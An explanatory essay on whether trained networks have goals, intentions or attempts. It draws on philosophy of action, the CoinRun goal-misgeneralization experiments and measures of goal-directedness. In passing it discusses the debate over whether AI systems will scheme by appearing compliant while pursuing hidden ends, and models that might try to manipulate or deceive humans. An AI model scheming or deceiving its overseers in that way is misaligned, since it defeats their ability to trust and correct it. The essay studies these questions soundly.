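# Whether trained neural networks have goals, intentions or attempts, and whether describing causes is enough

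## Trained networks and the words goal, intent and trying

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It turns an input, such as a passage of text or the pixels of a video game, into an output, such as a next word or a move. People who build and study these networks often describe them in words normally used for people and animals, such as saying that a model "tries" to win, "intends" to mislead, or "has the goal" of collecting coins. Engineers choose a score and an automatic procedure changes the network's numbers until the score improves, but nobody writes such a goal into the network. People attribute goals to it afterwards, when they see what the trained network does. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether these descriptions have a definite meaning, and whether they add anything to a description of the causes inside the network.

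### What training does to a network

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. An input enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple function to the next layer. The numbers produced along the way are the network's internal state, and the last layer's numbers are its output. After training, the weights stay fixed while the internal state changes with every input.

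At the start the weights are random and the output is useless. Gradient descent is the usual method for improving it. An essay on a simplified language model, *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent*, sets out the steps. The network receives some words from a training text and assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program looks up the word that really came next and calculates the loss, an error score. For a language model this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right word, so that a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 about 0.11. For each weight, the program then works out how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

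new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

The program repeats this over many examples. It comes to rest only where every slope is zero, which may be the lowest possible loss or merely the bottom of a nearby dip. The essay's author treats gradient descent as the optimiser here and the network as its product, which need not be an optimiser itself. (The author later conceded an error in the essay's mathematics of what gradient descent "truly" minimises, but the distinction between process and product does not depend on it.)

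The training program calculates the loss using a right answer that the network does not have when it produces its output. After training, the network runs without anyone calculating a loss. Gradient descent might produce a network that represents its own loss and acts to lower it, but we would need evidence about that particular network to establish this. The fact that we trained it to minimise the loss is not enough.

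The same holds for reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward. Training makes the actions that led to reward more probable. The finished network need not choose its actions according to reward, even when the reward is among its inputs. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert bot that already knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot and accumulated negative reward, although its observations included the reward throughout.

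### A research target built on the word "trying"

Alignment research aims to produce AI systems that do what their operators want, and one of its best-known definitions uses the mental verb "trying". Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He means this to describe the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. If the system buys apples because it thinks H likes them, when H prefers oranges, it has made a mistake but is still aligned. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this property by its usual name, intent alignment.

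The Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes that it is hard to understand or control what machine-learning systems are "trying" to do, with quotation marks around the verb. In the next sentence, about powerful models that might be trying to manipulate and deceive humans, it omits the quotation marks. Much of the literature is similarly inconsistent.

Christiano called his definition "extremely imprecise" and admitted that it is unclear how to apply "intention", "incentive" or "motive" to an AI system. He also rejected inferring a system's incentives from the objective that training optimised, because evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness and it would be wrong to conclude that every human aims to maximise it. He hoped that a more precise concept would turn up behind the imprecise one. The natural place to look for it is the philosophy of action, which has long studied these words.

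### What the words mean for people

A desire is, roughly, a state that disposes someone to bring something about, whereas a belief is a state that is supposed to match how things already are. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, retells Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man with a shopping list and a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list doesn't match the basket, he corrects the basket, but if the detective's list doesn't match, he corrects the list. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, and desires and intentions have the same direction of fit as the shopper's list.

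Intention is harder to define. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) introduces it in three forms: expressing an intention for the future, acting intentionally, and the intention with which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) treats explaining what unites them as the main problem of the field. Donald Davidson at first thought that acting with an intention was acting because of a favourable attitude towards some kind of action and a belief that this action was of that kind, so intention was not a separate state. He changed his mind because of cases of pure intending, such as a person who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book.

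Michael Bratman's account starts from those cases. He holds that an intention is more than the strongest desire of the moment because it commits the person to a plan. A set of study notes on his work, *Two Faces of Intention*, explains this commitment by how intentions shape later thinking. They raise the problem of how to carry them out, and they filter out conflicting options. Someone who intends to be in Leeds on Friday looks up trains and stops considering Friday invitations in London, while someone who merely wants to be there need not do either.

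Most philosophers now side with Davidson's later view that intending is a mental state, which then explains intentional action. Anscombe did not hold this view, and approached intentional action through the question "Why?" instead. A man who is asked why he is moving his arm up and down may answer that he is pumping water, and then that he is filling the cistern. His answers give the order of means and ends in what he is doing. Some of Anscombe's successors hold that to intend something is to be on the way to doing it, however little progress one has made. If they are right, anyone who searches inside a head or a network for the state that is the intention is looking for the wrong kind of thing.

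Philosophers dispute even the link between acting intentionally and intending. Suppose the man at the pump learns that the water contains poison and keeps pumping because he wants his wages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he poisons the household intentionally without intending to. Davidson's criterion for action was that the deed be "intentional under some description". According to a later entry in the encyclopedia, this link between action and intention is tricky to spell out. Some goal-directed activity is also simpler than intentional action, such as that of a spider, Harry Frankfurt's example. In an entry on action in the encyclopedia, the spider's activity is distinguished from mere involuntary behaviour, and both are placed below what a person does intentionally.

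Trying, the word that intent alignment uses, turns out to demand surprisingly little. Holguín and Lederman (2023), in *Trying without fail*, argue that people can try to do what they believe impossible, what they do not want, and what they do not intend:

- A person who is certain that a brick wall will not fall can push it as hard as possible to prove its strength to the shareholders of a wall-building company. Someone who only pretended to try would be committing fraud.
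- A weak chess player faces a much stronger friend, who would be heartbroken to lose and equally heartbroken to notice a sham contest. The sensible course is to try as hard as one can to win, while not wanting to win.
- The buyer of a ticket in a fair lottery is trying to win it. It would be odd to say that she intends to.

Their main thesis is the stronger claim that a person tries to do something if and only if they try to try to do it. They suspect that trying and trying to try are the same thing. Part of their argument is that no one can describe how a person could try to try to do something, such as lift a rock with their mind, and fail even to try. Conversely, someone advised to "try to try something impossible" can follow the advice just by trying something impossible.

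All of this is contested. Hugh McCann and Frederick Adams deny that the wall-pusher is really trying, and Brian O'Shaughnessy thought talk of trying to try was unintelligible. In one apparent counterexample, a yoga teacher tells a student not to try to breathe from the diaphragm, but to let it happen. The student does try, but it seems wrong to add that he tried to try. Holguín and Lederman answer that the example seems convincing only if "try" means "consciously try". Another objection is that animals lack the concept of trying, and so could hardly try to try. Holguín and Lederman reply that a bear can try to eat a smartphone without having the concept of a smartphone. They qualify their conclusion about animals with "provided they do try at all".

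That condition is the part that matters for networks. The paper is about the ordinary English verb, nearly all its examples are people, and it offers no analysis of what makes something capable of trying. It removes several reasons for denying that a network tries (it has no desire, no belief in success, no plan) but gives no reason to say that it does. It also raises a problem for intent alignment. Christiano wanted "trying" to describe motives, but the chess player tries her hardest to win and her motive is to be seen trying. A system could try to do what its operator wants with that same motive, and the definition as worded would count it as aligned.

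Three more terms recur in the arguments about networks. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs, desires, intentions and attempts. The causal role of a state consists of what typically causes it and what it causes. Thirst, for example, is caused by lack of water and causes drinking. An intervention changes one internal state from outside, without directly changing anything else, so that the experimenter can see what changes as a result. An experimenter might overwrite the activity that responds to coins in a game-playing network while keeping the picture on the screen the same.

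### The CoinRun policy

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game built to test how trained programs perform on new levels. A character starts at the far left, a coin lies at the far right, and obstacles between them kill the character on contact. The only reward comes from collecting the coin.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the game to separate reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level. They trained a policy, meaning a network that takes in the screen and outputs a move, on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Then they tested the policy on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. It kept its skill at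 dodging enemies and crossing gaps, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their trained policy on 50,000 levels. It picked up the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude program that only moved, jumped or ducked to the right. They attribute the 3.63-point gap, plausibly, to the trained policy's skill at staying alive and not getting stuck. They had an interest in a poor result for the ordinary policy because they were promoting their company's own remedy, which reached 71.70%, but they report that one of the original authors found their scoring reasonable. They also show the policy jumping up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

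The policy went for the coin far more reliably when Langosco and colleagues put it in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, and larger shares helped more. This result did not fully carry over to their other games. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, they varied the cheese's position over a gradually larger region during training, and the policy kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

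They also made the end wall permeable, because the first test could not show whether the CoinRun policy was going right or going to the wall. In all 114 cases in which the policy reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. The training method also produces a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the policy's training. Over 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall even though the policy ran past it, and the critic and the policy share most of one network.

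### Four things "its goal is X" may report

The sentence "its goal was the coin" can mean at least four different things about this policy, and some of them can be true while others are false.

The word "goal" may describe a pattern in behaviour. Shah and colleagues call behaviour in a given setting consistent with the goal of doing X if one can view it as doing X well. This requires neither an internal representation of the goal nor a "desire" to pursue it, and several goals may fit at once. On the training levels, the behaviour is consistent with getting the coin, going right and reaching the wall. On the test levels, it is no longer consistent with getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues give a more formal version, which compares how probable a path through the game is if something is pursuing one of a range of rewards with how probable it is if that thing is following a fixed rule from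 observation to action. They computed this only for a small grid world, and found a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the target's former location was goal-directed, compared with 0.0674 for a path of mostly random wandering.

The word "goal" may describe an internal state that carries information about the coin and steers the moves towards it. Moving the coin changes the input and is not an intervention in the sense above, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about this reading. The critic illustrates the risk of identifying such a state too quickly. Anyone who found a quantity in the network that peaks at the wall, and concluded that the wall was the goal, would have mispredicted the policy all 114 times.

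Saying that the network's goal is to get coins may describe the history of selection in training. Touching the coin triggered the reward, so in a reasonable sense training selected these weights for getting coins. But getting coins and going right always occurred together in training, so every update that strengthened one strengthened the other by just as much. We can't tell from this history alone which of the two the network learned.

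The word "goal" may also describe the designer's purpose. Cobbe and colleagues write that the goal of each level is to collect the coin. This was true before any network was trained, and it would still be true if the network playing the level had random weights and walked into the first obstacle.

Much confusion comes from switching between these senses of "goal". The term "goal misgeneralization", which describes what happened in CoinRun, involves two of them. The goal in the agent's behaviour differed from the goal the reward was meant to teach.

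### Was it ever trying to get the coin?

During training, an observer would readily have said that the agent was trying to get the coin. Its character ran through a hundred thousand different levels, avoided everything lethal and ended up at the coin. The policy did not change between the end of training and the test, in which the coin lay in the middle of the level. If the agent was not trying to get the coin during the test, it is hard to see how it could have been trying to get it at the end of training.

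An example from Holguín and Lederman suggests one way to resist this. Uma wants to kill Bill and presses a button that sends an arrow at random down one of nine paths, of which only the third leads to him. They judge that she is trying both to kill Bill and to send the arrow down path three. Similarly, a human player who knew that the coin was always at the right-hand end, and ran there to get it, would be trying both to reach that end and to get the coin. But the judgment about Uma depends on her wanting Bill dead and knowing about path three. For the policy to count as going right in order to get the coin, something in it would have to link the two. When the coin was elsewhere, the policy ran past it, as one would expect if no such link existed.

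The better answer is that the policy was never trying to get the coin, at least if "trying" implies that the coin affected where the policy went. The experiments do not settle whether it was trying to go right. Judging by the levels it could cross, its activity was at least as goal-directed as a spider's. Explaining the results does not require an intention in Bratman's sense, with a plan and a filter on options. Armstrong and colleagues write that on one level the policy was "too afraid to go near the monsters", and apologise for the anthropomorphism in a footnote. Researchers use "goal" without such an apology, and the disagreement is over whether the word needs one.

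There are four main positions on whether trained networks have goals. The first is that a goal is a pattern in behaviour, so a system has whatever goal best predicts what it will do. This idea goes back to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. The second is that a goal is a state inside the system that represents an outcome and steers behaviour towards it, so we would have to inspect a network to find out whether it has one. The third is that we should describe only the causal roles of internal states and stop talking about goals, whether or not functionalists are right that a mental state is nothing more than its causal role. The fourth is doubt that mental words apply to trained networks at all, however well those words help us predict the output.

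## Goals as patterns in behaviour

On the behavioural view, a system has the goal of getting coins if treating it as wanting coins is a good way to predict what it will do. People attribute goals to one another in the same way. Someone who sees a colleague get up, walk round a desk and reach for the window latch concludes, without examining her brain, that she wants the window open, and expects her to try the other window if the latch is stuck. If behaviour is enough to attribute a goal to a colleague, it is hard to say why a network should have to meet a higher standard.

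### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we work from its material make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we work from what its makers built it to do and assume that it isn't broken. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, and the prediction takes four steps:

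1. Decide to treat the thing as rational.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it can perceive.
3. Work out what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

This stance is only useful if it gives predictions that we could not get more easily another way. Saying that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees adds no predictions for anyone who already knows what thermostats are for. But few of a chess program's opponents could predict its next move from its code, and they do quite well by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen.

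Dennett, in *True Believers* (1981), imagines Martians who can predict all human movements from physics alone. A woman takes a phone call from her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner and will buy wine on the way. A human who overhears her predicts that a car will soon pull up and two people will get out, one with a bottle. A Martian has to calculate the whole route to reach the same prediction, and the human's success looks like magic to him. If a road is closed, the husband takes another and the human's prediction still comes true. Dennett argues that the Martian, though he can predict every movement, has missed a pattern that holds across many different physical details.

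Dennett compares two ways of thinking about belief. Whether someone has a belief may be like whether they have a virus, which is an internal fact that outsiders can make good guesses about. Or it may be like whether someone has style or talent, where the answer depends partly on what the questioner is interested in. Dennett wants a view between these two, in which beliefs are objective but only someone who uses the intentional stance can detect them.

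### Patterns and compression

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) explains this objectivity through compression. Data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has found that description. Suppose a policy makes 100 moves, each to the left or to the right. Listing them takes 100 bits. If 90 of them are to the right, a code designed for one exception in ten takes about 47 bits, plus a few to state the rule, and this saving is a fact about the moves that anyone can check.

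Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is not a physical part of the chair, but engineers need to take it into account to design chairs that don't fall over. He contrasts this with the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost, which is equally well defined but useless. Dennett thinks beliefs and desires, like centres of gravity, deserve to count as real because they are useful in good theories.

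Dennett accepts that two people may find different patterns in the same data, one simpler but with more exceptions, and that there may be no further fact about which is correct. Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, objects that this notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to support realism about the mind, and that Dennett avoids explaining how the intentional level relates to more physical ones. The objection has some force, because the path of a falling stone compresses extremely well and nobody thinks the stone has a goal. Compression shows that there is a regularity, but the behavioural view needs a further criterion to pick out the regularities that are goals. The natural candidate is the feature in the Martian example, that the same end comes about by different routes when circumstances change.

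*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* (2024) argues that the intentional stance is the best available tool for large language models. Knowing about graphics cards and layers hardly helps a user predict a model's answer to a prompt, but it often helps to treat the model as someone who knows certain things and is pursuing a task. One reader replied that language models still have "shocking gaps", such as invented facts, where these predictions fail. Another pointed out that nobody expects a thermostat to make long-term plans just because it "wants" a certain temperature. We expect different things of a person who wants something than of a thermostat, and we would have to learn which expectations suit a language model. This second criticism will probably last longer, because it would apply even to a model that never invented anything.

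### Goal reductionism

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) apply a behavioural view of goals to neural networks. They dispute the prediction that future AI systems will scheme, meaning they will act as their developers want while secretly pursuing other ends. They think many people who worry about scheming assume goal realism, the view that a system's goal comes before its behaviour and explains it. In the most literal version of this view, the network contains a "goal slot", and changing its contents would redirect all the network's abilities to a new end.

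Belrose and Pope defend goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals only classifies patterns of behaviour. Training gives a network many heuristics, and different contexts trigger different ones. In a platform game these might include jumping at the edge of a gap and running when the floor ahead is clear. If one goal sums up the resulting behaviour, people may say that the network has that goal.

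Belrose and Pope argue that a network with a separate goal slot could not specialise, because it would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal in case it mattered for another. They add that engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by joining separately trained modules. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answered that training something as a whole doesn't stop it from becoming modular, since evolution selected whole organisms and they turned out very modular. Belrose and Pope also use the example of an imaginary hospital planner to argue that an explicit internal objective may be a poor guide to what a system does.

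They also claim a practical advantage, which is that researchers can study goals by studying training data. If the data show people or programs pursuing some goal, a network that imitates the data well will behave in ways that we can also describe as pursuing that goal. They admit that studying the data doesn't settle which patterns will prevail in unfamiliar situations, which was the difficulty in CoinRun.

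Belrose and Pope's most philosophical argument, made in a footnote, starts from the claim that goals supervene on behaviour, which means that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behaviour would change in at least one possible scenario. Anyone who denies this has to accept differences in goals that could never have practical consequences. If X supervenes on Y, philosophers generally take this as a sign that Y is more basic, so behaviour would be more basic than goals. Belrose and Pope add that goals may not supervene on brain states alone, because a change in someone's surroundings might change their goal while their brain stays the same. They concede that the argument is not airtight.

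The supervenience claim is plausible, but it doesn't show that behaviour is more basic than goals. A person's blood group cannot change unless the result of some possible blood test would change too. Blood groups therefore supervene on possible test results, but the blood group explains the results. An opponent could also use the same reasoning to conclude that a network's weights are more basic than its behaviour, since what the network would do in every possible scenario depends on its weights.

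### The dispute about behaviourism

Wentworth similarly replied that even if everything reduces to something simpler, goals might reduce to a mechanism inside the system rather than to behaviour. Belrose referred him to the footnote. Wentworth called its argument decent but did not accept it.

He also complained that the last few sentences of their case for goal reductionism amounted to behaviourism about language models. Behaviourists tried to explain what animals and people do from stimuli, rewards and responses, without referring to inner states. Wentworth wrote that psychologists had good reasons to abandon this programme and that he expected those reasons to apply to language models too. He did not list them, but a standard one comes from experiments on rats. Tolman and Honzik (1930) let rats wander through a maze for ten days without any reward. When food then appeared at the end, the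 rats soon made as few errors as rats that had received food all along. They had evidently learned the layout earlier, though neither their rewards nor their previous behaviour had shown it.

Belrose replied that psychologists had abandoned behaviourism for bad reasons, and that the field's trouble in replicating its own findings was no advertisement for its judgment. The more interesting part of the reply was about training. The equations of an algorithm such as REINFORCE directly raise the probability of some actions and lower that of others. In its simplest form, REINFORCE works like this:

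change in weights = learning rate × reward × slope of log(probability of the action taken)

If an action leads to a high reward, the weights change in the direction that makes that action more probable. The equation has no term for a goal. Belrose also mentioned direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other.

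This is a good reason not to assume that training installs a goal, but a weaker reason to think that only behaviour matters, because the equation describes a change to the weights. Many different changes to the weights would make the same action more probable in the same situation, and they can have different effects in other situations. Which of these changes gradient descent finds is a question about the network's internals. Wentworth himself thought that Belrose and Pope's overall point was probably mostly true of language models, though false of humans.

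Belrose and Pope count Dennett as an ally, which is doubtful. A comment on *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* points out that Dennett criticised behaviourism in his essay *Skinner Skinned* and expected explanations of intention to refer to internal states as well as behaviour. Someone can agree with Dennett that goals are patterns in behaviour and still expect something inside the system to explain those patterns.

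### A formal measure

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The better a goal predicts a system's choices, the higher the number. The paper's running example is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and moves one way or the other.

The calculation starts with a choice of decision (the mouse's move) and of a utility function, which gives each outcome a score, say +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A prediction then has to allow for incompetence, since a clumsy mouse may want cheese as much as a skilful one. For every average score that a mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves it, which assumes as little as possible about how the mouse chooses. For a single decision, these policies all have the same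 form:

probability of a move ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the move)

At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it heads for the cheese more and more reliably. The last step is to find the β that best predicts the mouse's actual moves, and to compare the prediction with a random guess:

MEG = highest average, over the possible values of β, of [log(predicted probability of the move made) − log(1 / number of possible moves)]

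The score for several decisions is the sum of their contributions. With natural logarithms, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and so does any system that cannot affect the outcome. If nobody knows which goal to test, an algorithm can search a range of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour.

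MacDermott and colleagues tried this in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent has to reach a goal square without letting the wind blow it over a cliff. The optimal policy scored 37.8 for the environment's own reward. The score fell to 2.4 when 10% of moves were random, 0.20 at 50% and 0.001 at 80%. The first drop is surprisingly steep, probably because the method models serious mistakes as rarer than minor ones, whereas these policies' random moves were as likely to go towards the cliff as in any other direction.

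They also made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The optimal policy's score for the real reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8 with three squares, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Achieving an easy goal is weaker evidence of goal-directedness, because many policies do it by accident. But when the algorithm could search for a utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted their moves better than the reward they were optimal for.

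### Going right and getting the coin

If the policy with 100 moves goes right 90 times, the best prediction from the goal "go right" assigns a probability of 0.9 to going right on each move. Using logarithms to base 2, the average log probability is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47, compared with −1 for random guessing. Predictions based on the goal are therefore about 0.53 bits per move better than chance. Over 100 moves that comes to about 53 bits, the same saving as in the compression example, because better predictions allow a shorter code.

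Suppose the coin was on the right every time. The goal "get the coin" then gives every move the same probability as "go right", so it also scores 0.53, and no analysis of these 100 choices can distinguish the two goals. But if the coin is on the left in half of the choices and the policy still goes right nine times out of ten, "go right" still scores 0.53 and "get the coin" scores zero. If the coin is on the left in only two of the 100 choices, "get the coin" scores about 0.48.

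Someone who holds the behavioural view can accept all of this. On that view, a goal is what predicts behaviour across many possible scenarios, so the remedy is to observe more scenarios. CoinRun supports this reply, since Langosco and colleagues ruled out both the coin and the wall as the goal by changing the levels, without needing to look inside the network.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the situations in which the system has acted, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different surroundings. The score also depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher tests. Any policy that always makes the same choice in a given situation has maximal goal-directedness towards its own actions, since we can invent a utility function that rewards exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore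 think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would reveal little. They suggest that understanding a network's internal algorithm might eventually be a better guide, although they considered behavioural methods more practical for the time being.

### Mice, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise the measure using three variations on the mouse example. In the first, there is no cheese in the grid, so every strategy is equally good and aimless wandering counts as optimal. In the second, a stone replaces the mouse. It cannot move, so it cannot do better or worse than chance at getting the cheese. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They argue from these cases that the measure does not distinguish having a goal from being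 able to reach it.

The cases are weaker objections than they seem. In each of them, all the available policies do equally well, so the goal predicts behaviour no better than a random guess and the formula gives zero. Rajcic and Søgaard recognise this for the grid without cheese, but object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour counts as equally directed towards the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues read a zero as a lack of evidence, which is more natural, because a mouse could badly want cheese and still show no evidence of it in a grid without any.

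The black hole example raises a problem, because whether the mouse looks goal-directed depends on how a researcher models it. The mouse scores zero if the outcome is being swallowed, but it might score highly if the outcome is its direction of travel.

Their objection about detail is more general. A mouse that always runs to the cheese might have the goal of eating this piece of cheese, eating any cheese, or no longer being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now or be content to claim it for later, and it might even settle for cream cheese or for legal ownership of the cheese. We can add a condition to any goal that fits its behaviour and get a more specific goal that fits as well. Experiments can rule out some of these, for example by swapping the cheese, but there will always be more. People's goals are vague in the same way, though. Someone who wants cheese may never have thought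 about legal ownership, and we still say she wants cheese. The objection counts against goals with perfectly precise contents, but the behavioural view doesn't require goals to be that precise.

Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse. Both mice can smell the cheese and watch each other, and they compete to reach it first. If one moves away, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the best response depends on what the first mouse expects the other to do. The simple causal diagrams behind the measure cannot represent this circular influence. Game theory can, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This matters for AI systems that deal with people and with one another. But it is a limit on what we can compute, and Rajcic and Søgaard say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

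They don't think looking inside the system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can realise the same goal in too many different ways for anyone to recognise it from the weights. The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the tasks only involved sorting points into two groups, which barely counts as having a goal, and because, as they acknowledge, the classifiers may have been unsuited to the job.

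Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system. They recommend watching how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations with many agents. They are right that the choice of model is not objective, but once someone has fixed the decisions, the outcomes and the prediction method, the 0.53 bits do not depend on the observer. Dennett could accept that the score depends on the choice of model, since he never claimed that a system has only one real pattern.

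### Preferences and irrationality

In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann divide the explanation of an agent's behaviour into a reward function, which represents its preferences, and a planner, which represents how rationally it turns them into actions. They prove that behaviour, even if we could observe all of it, constrains only the combination of the two. Someone who always picks tea over coffee may prefer tea and choose well, but she may also prefer coffee and choose as badly as possible, or have no preference and pick tea out of habit.

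Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this problem, because the absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation of the same behaviour can be. For example, a rational coffee-hater can be redescribed as a perfectly irrational coffee-lover just by putting minus signs on the reward and the planner. A realistic account of a person's preferences and weaknesses would probably be longer than either description. To choose between them, we need an assumption about how rational the agent is, which we cannot get from its behaviour.

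The maximum entropy measure has the same ambiguity. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, the same as a mouse that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the first mouse a negative score, which in effect assumes that mice don't systematically defeat their own purposes. Dennett makes this assumption openly in the first step of his method. The assumption is reasonable for mice and people, but it means that one can't identify the goal from behaviour alone.

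### Testing language models with blocks

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tackle the confusion between wanting and being able in a different way. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its capabilities for a given goal, and measure it by comparing the model's performance with what it could have achieved:

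goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance at full ability − random performance)

A model scores 0.5 if it builds a 16 cm tower when choosing blocks at random would give 15 cm and using its abilities fully would give 17 cm. Testing the model on parts of the task separately shows what it is able to do. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this approach could in theory deal with their examples of the stone and the black hole.

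The experiments used a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, with a random error of about 10% each time. In one task it had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In others it had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the program replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and inserted distracting passages from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each setting.

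Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most then built worse towers than they could have. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking any more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built specified arrangements almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out the arrangement, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

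The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in a further test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. However, the tests all used one toy environment, and much stronger models have since replaced the eight models tested. Everitt and colleagues also had to leave out reasoning models because they kept making up the environment's replies.

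The scores measure only how well the model pursues the goal stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring every block ten times. A low score is therefore equally consistent with a model that pursues tall towers half-heartedly and one that is fully committed to both tall towers and short answers. An experimenter could try to tell them apart by changing how much text each measurement takes, but would still have to assume that the model balances the two aims sensibly.

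## Goals as internal states that steer behaviour

A model that aims only weakly for tall towers and one that aims for both tall towers and short answers may build exactly the same towers, but they presumably differ internally. If a goal is an internal state, that difference determines which goals each model has. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this view its best-known form. He held that beliefs and desires are states inside the thinker that have content (they are about something) and causal powers (they make the thinker do things).

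### Fodor's requirement

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report two conditions that Fodor placed on the causal powers of a genuine mental representation. It has to cause behaviour, and do so in the way folk psychology would lead us to expect. A belief that it is raining would make someone take an umbrella if she wanted to stay dry, and leave it at home if she wanted to get wet. A state that carries information about rain but only makes her sneeze is not such a belief. Philosophers call this view representationalism. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote an estimate that most contemporary philosophers of mind probably accept some form of it for belief.

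The main argument for the view is that goals are supposed to explain behaviour. In CoinRun, researchers had to move the coin to learn that the policy would ignore it. If they had known which internal state drove the policy, they could have predicted this.

A goal can also exist without producing any behaviour. A thirsty, paralysed man wants water, although he does nothing to get it. Someone who holds the behavioural view can answer that the man would drink if he could. That is true, but it seems to be true because he is thirsty.

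### Four tests for a goal

Fodor's requirement applies to beliefs as well as desires, so it can't identify goals without further conditions. The four tests below combine conditions from Dennett and the accounts in this section, though none of these sources gives this list.

- Content: the state stands for an outcome, such as having the coin.
- Control: changing the state redirects action. If an experimenter makes it stand for the wall instead of the coin, the system should head for the wall.
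- Flexible means: if something blocks the usual route, the system acts differently and still pursues the outcome, like Dennett's husband who takes another road home.
- Persistence: the state lasts until the outcome comes about or the system revises the goal.

Content and control come from Fodor, and persistence comes from Bratman's work on intention. According to the summary of Bratman's work in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), one role of intention is that agents keep track of whether their attempts are succeeding.

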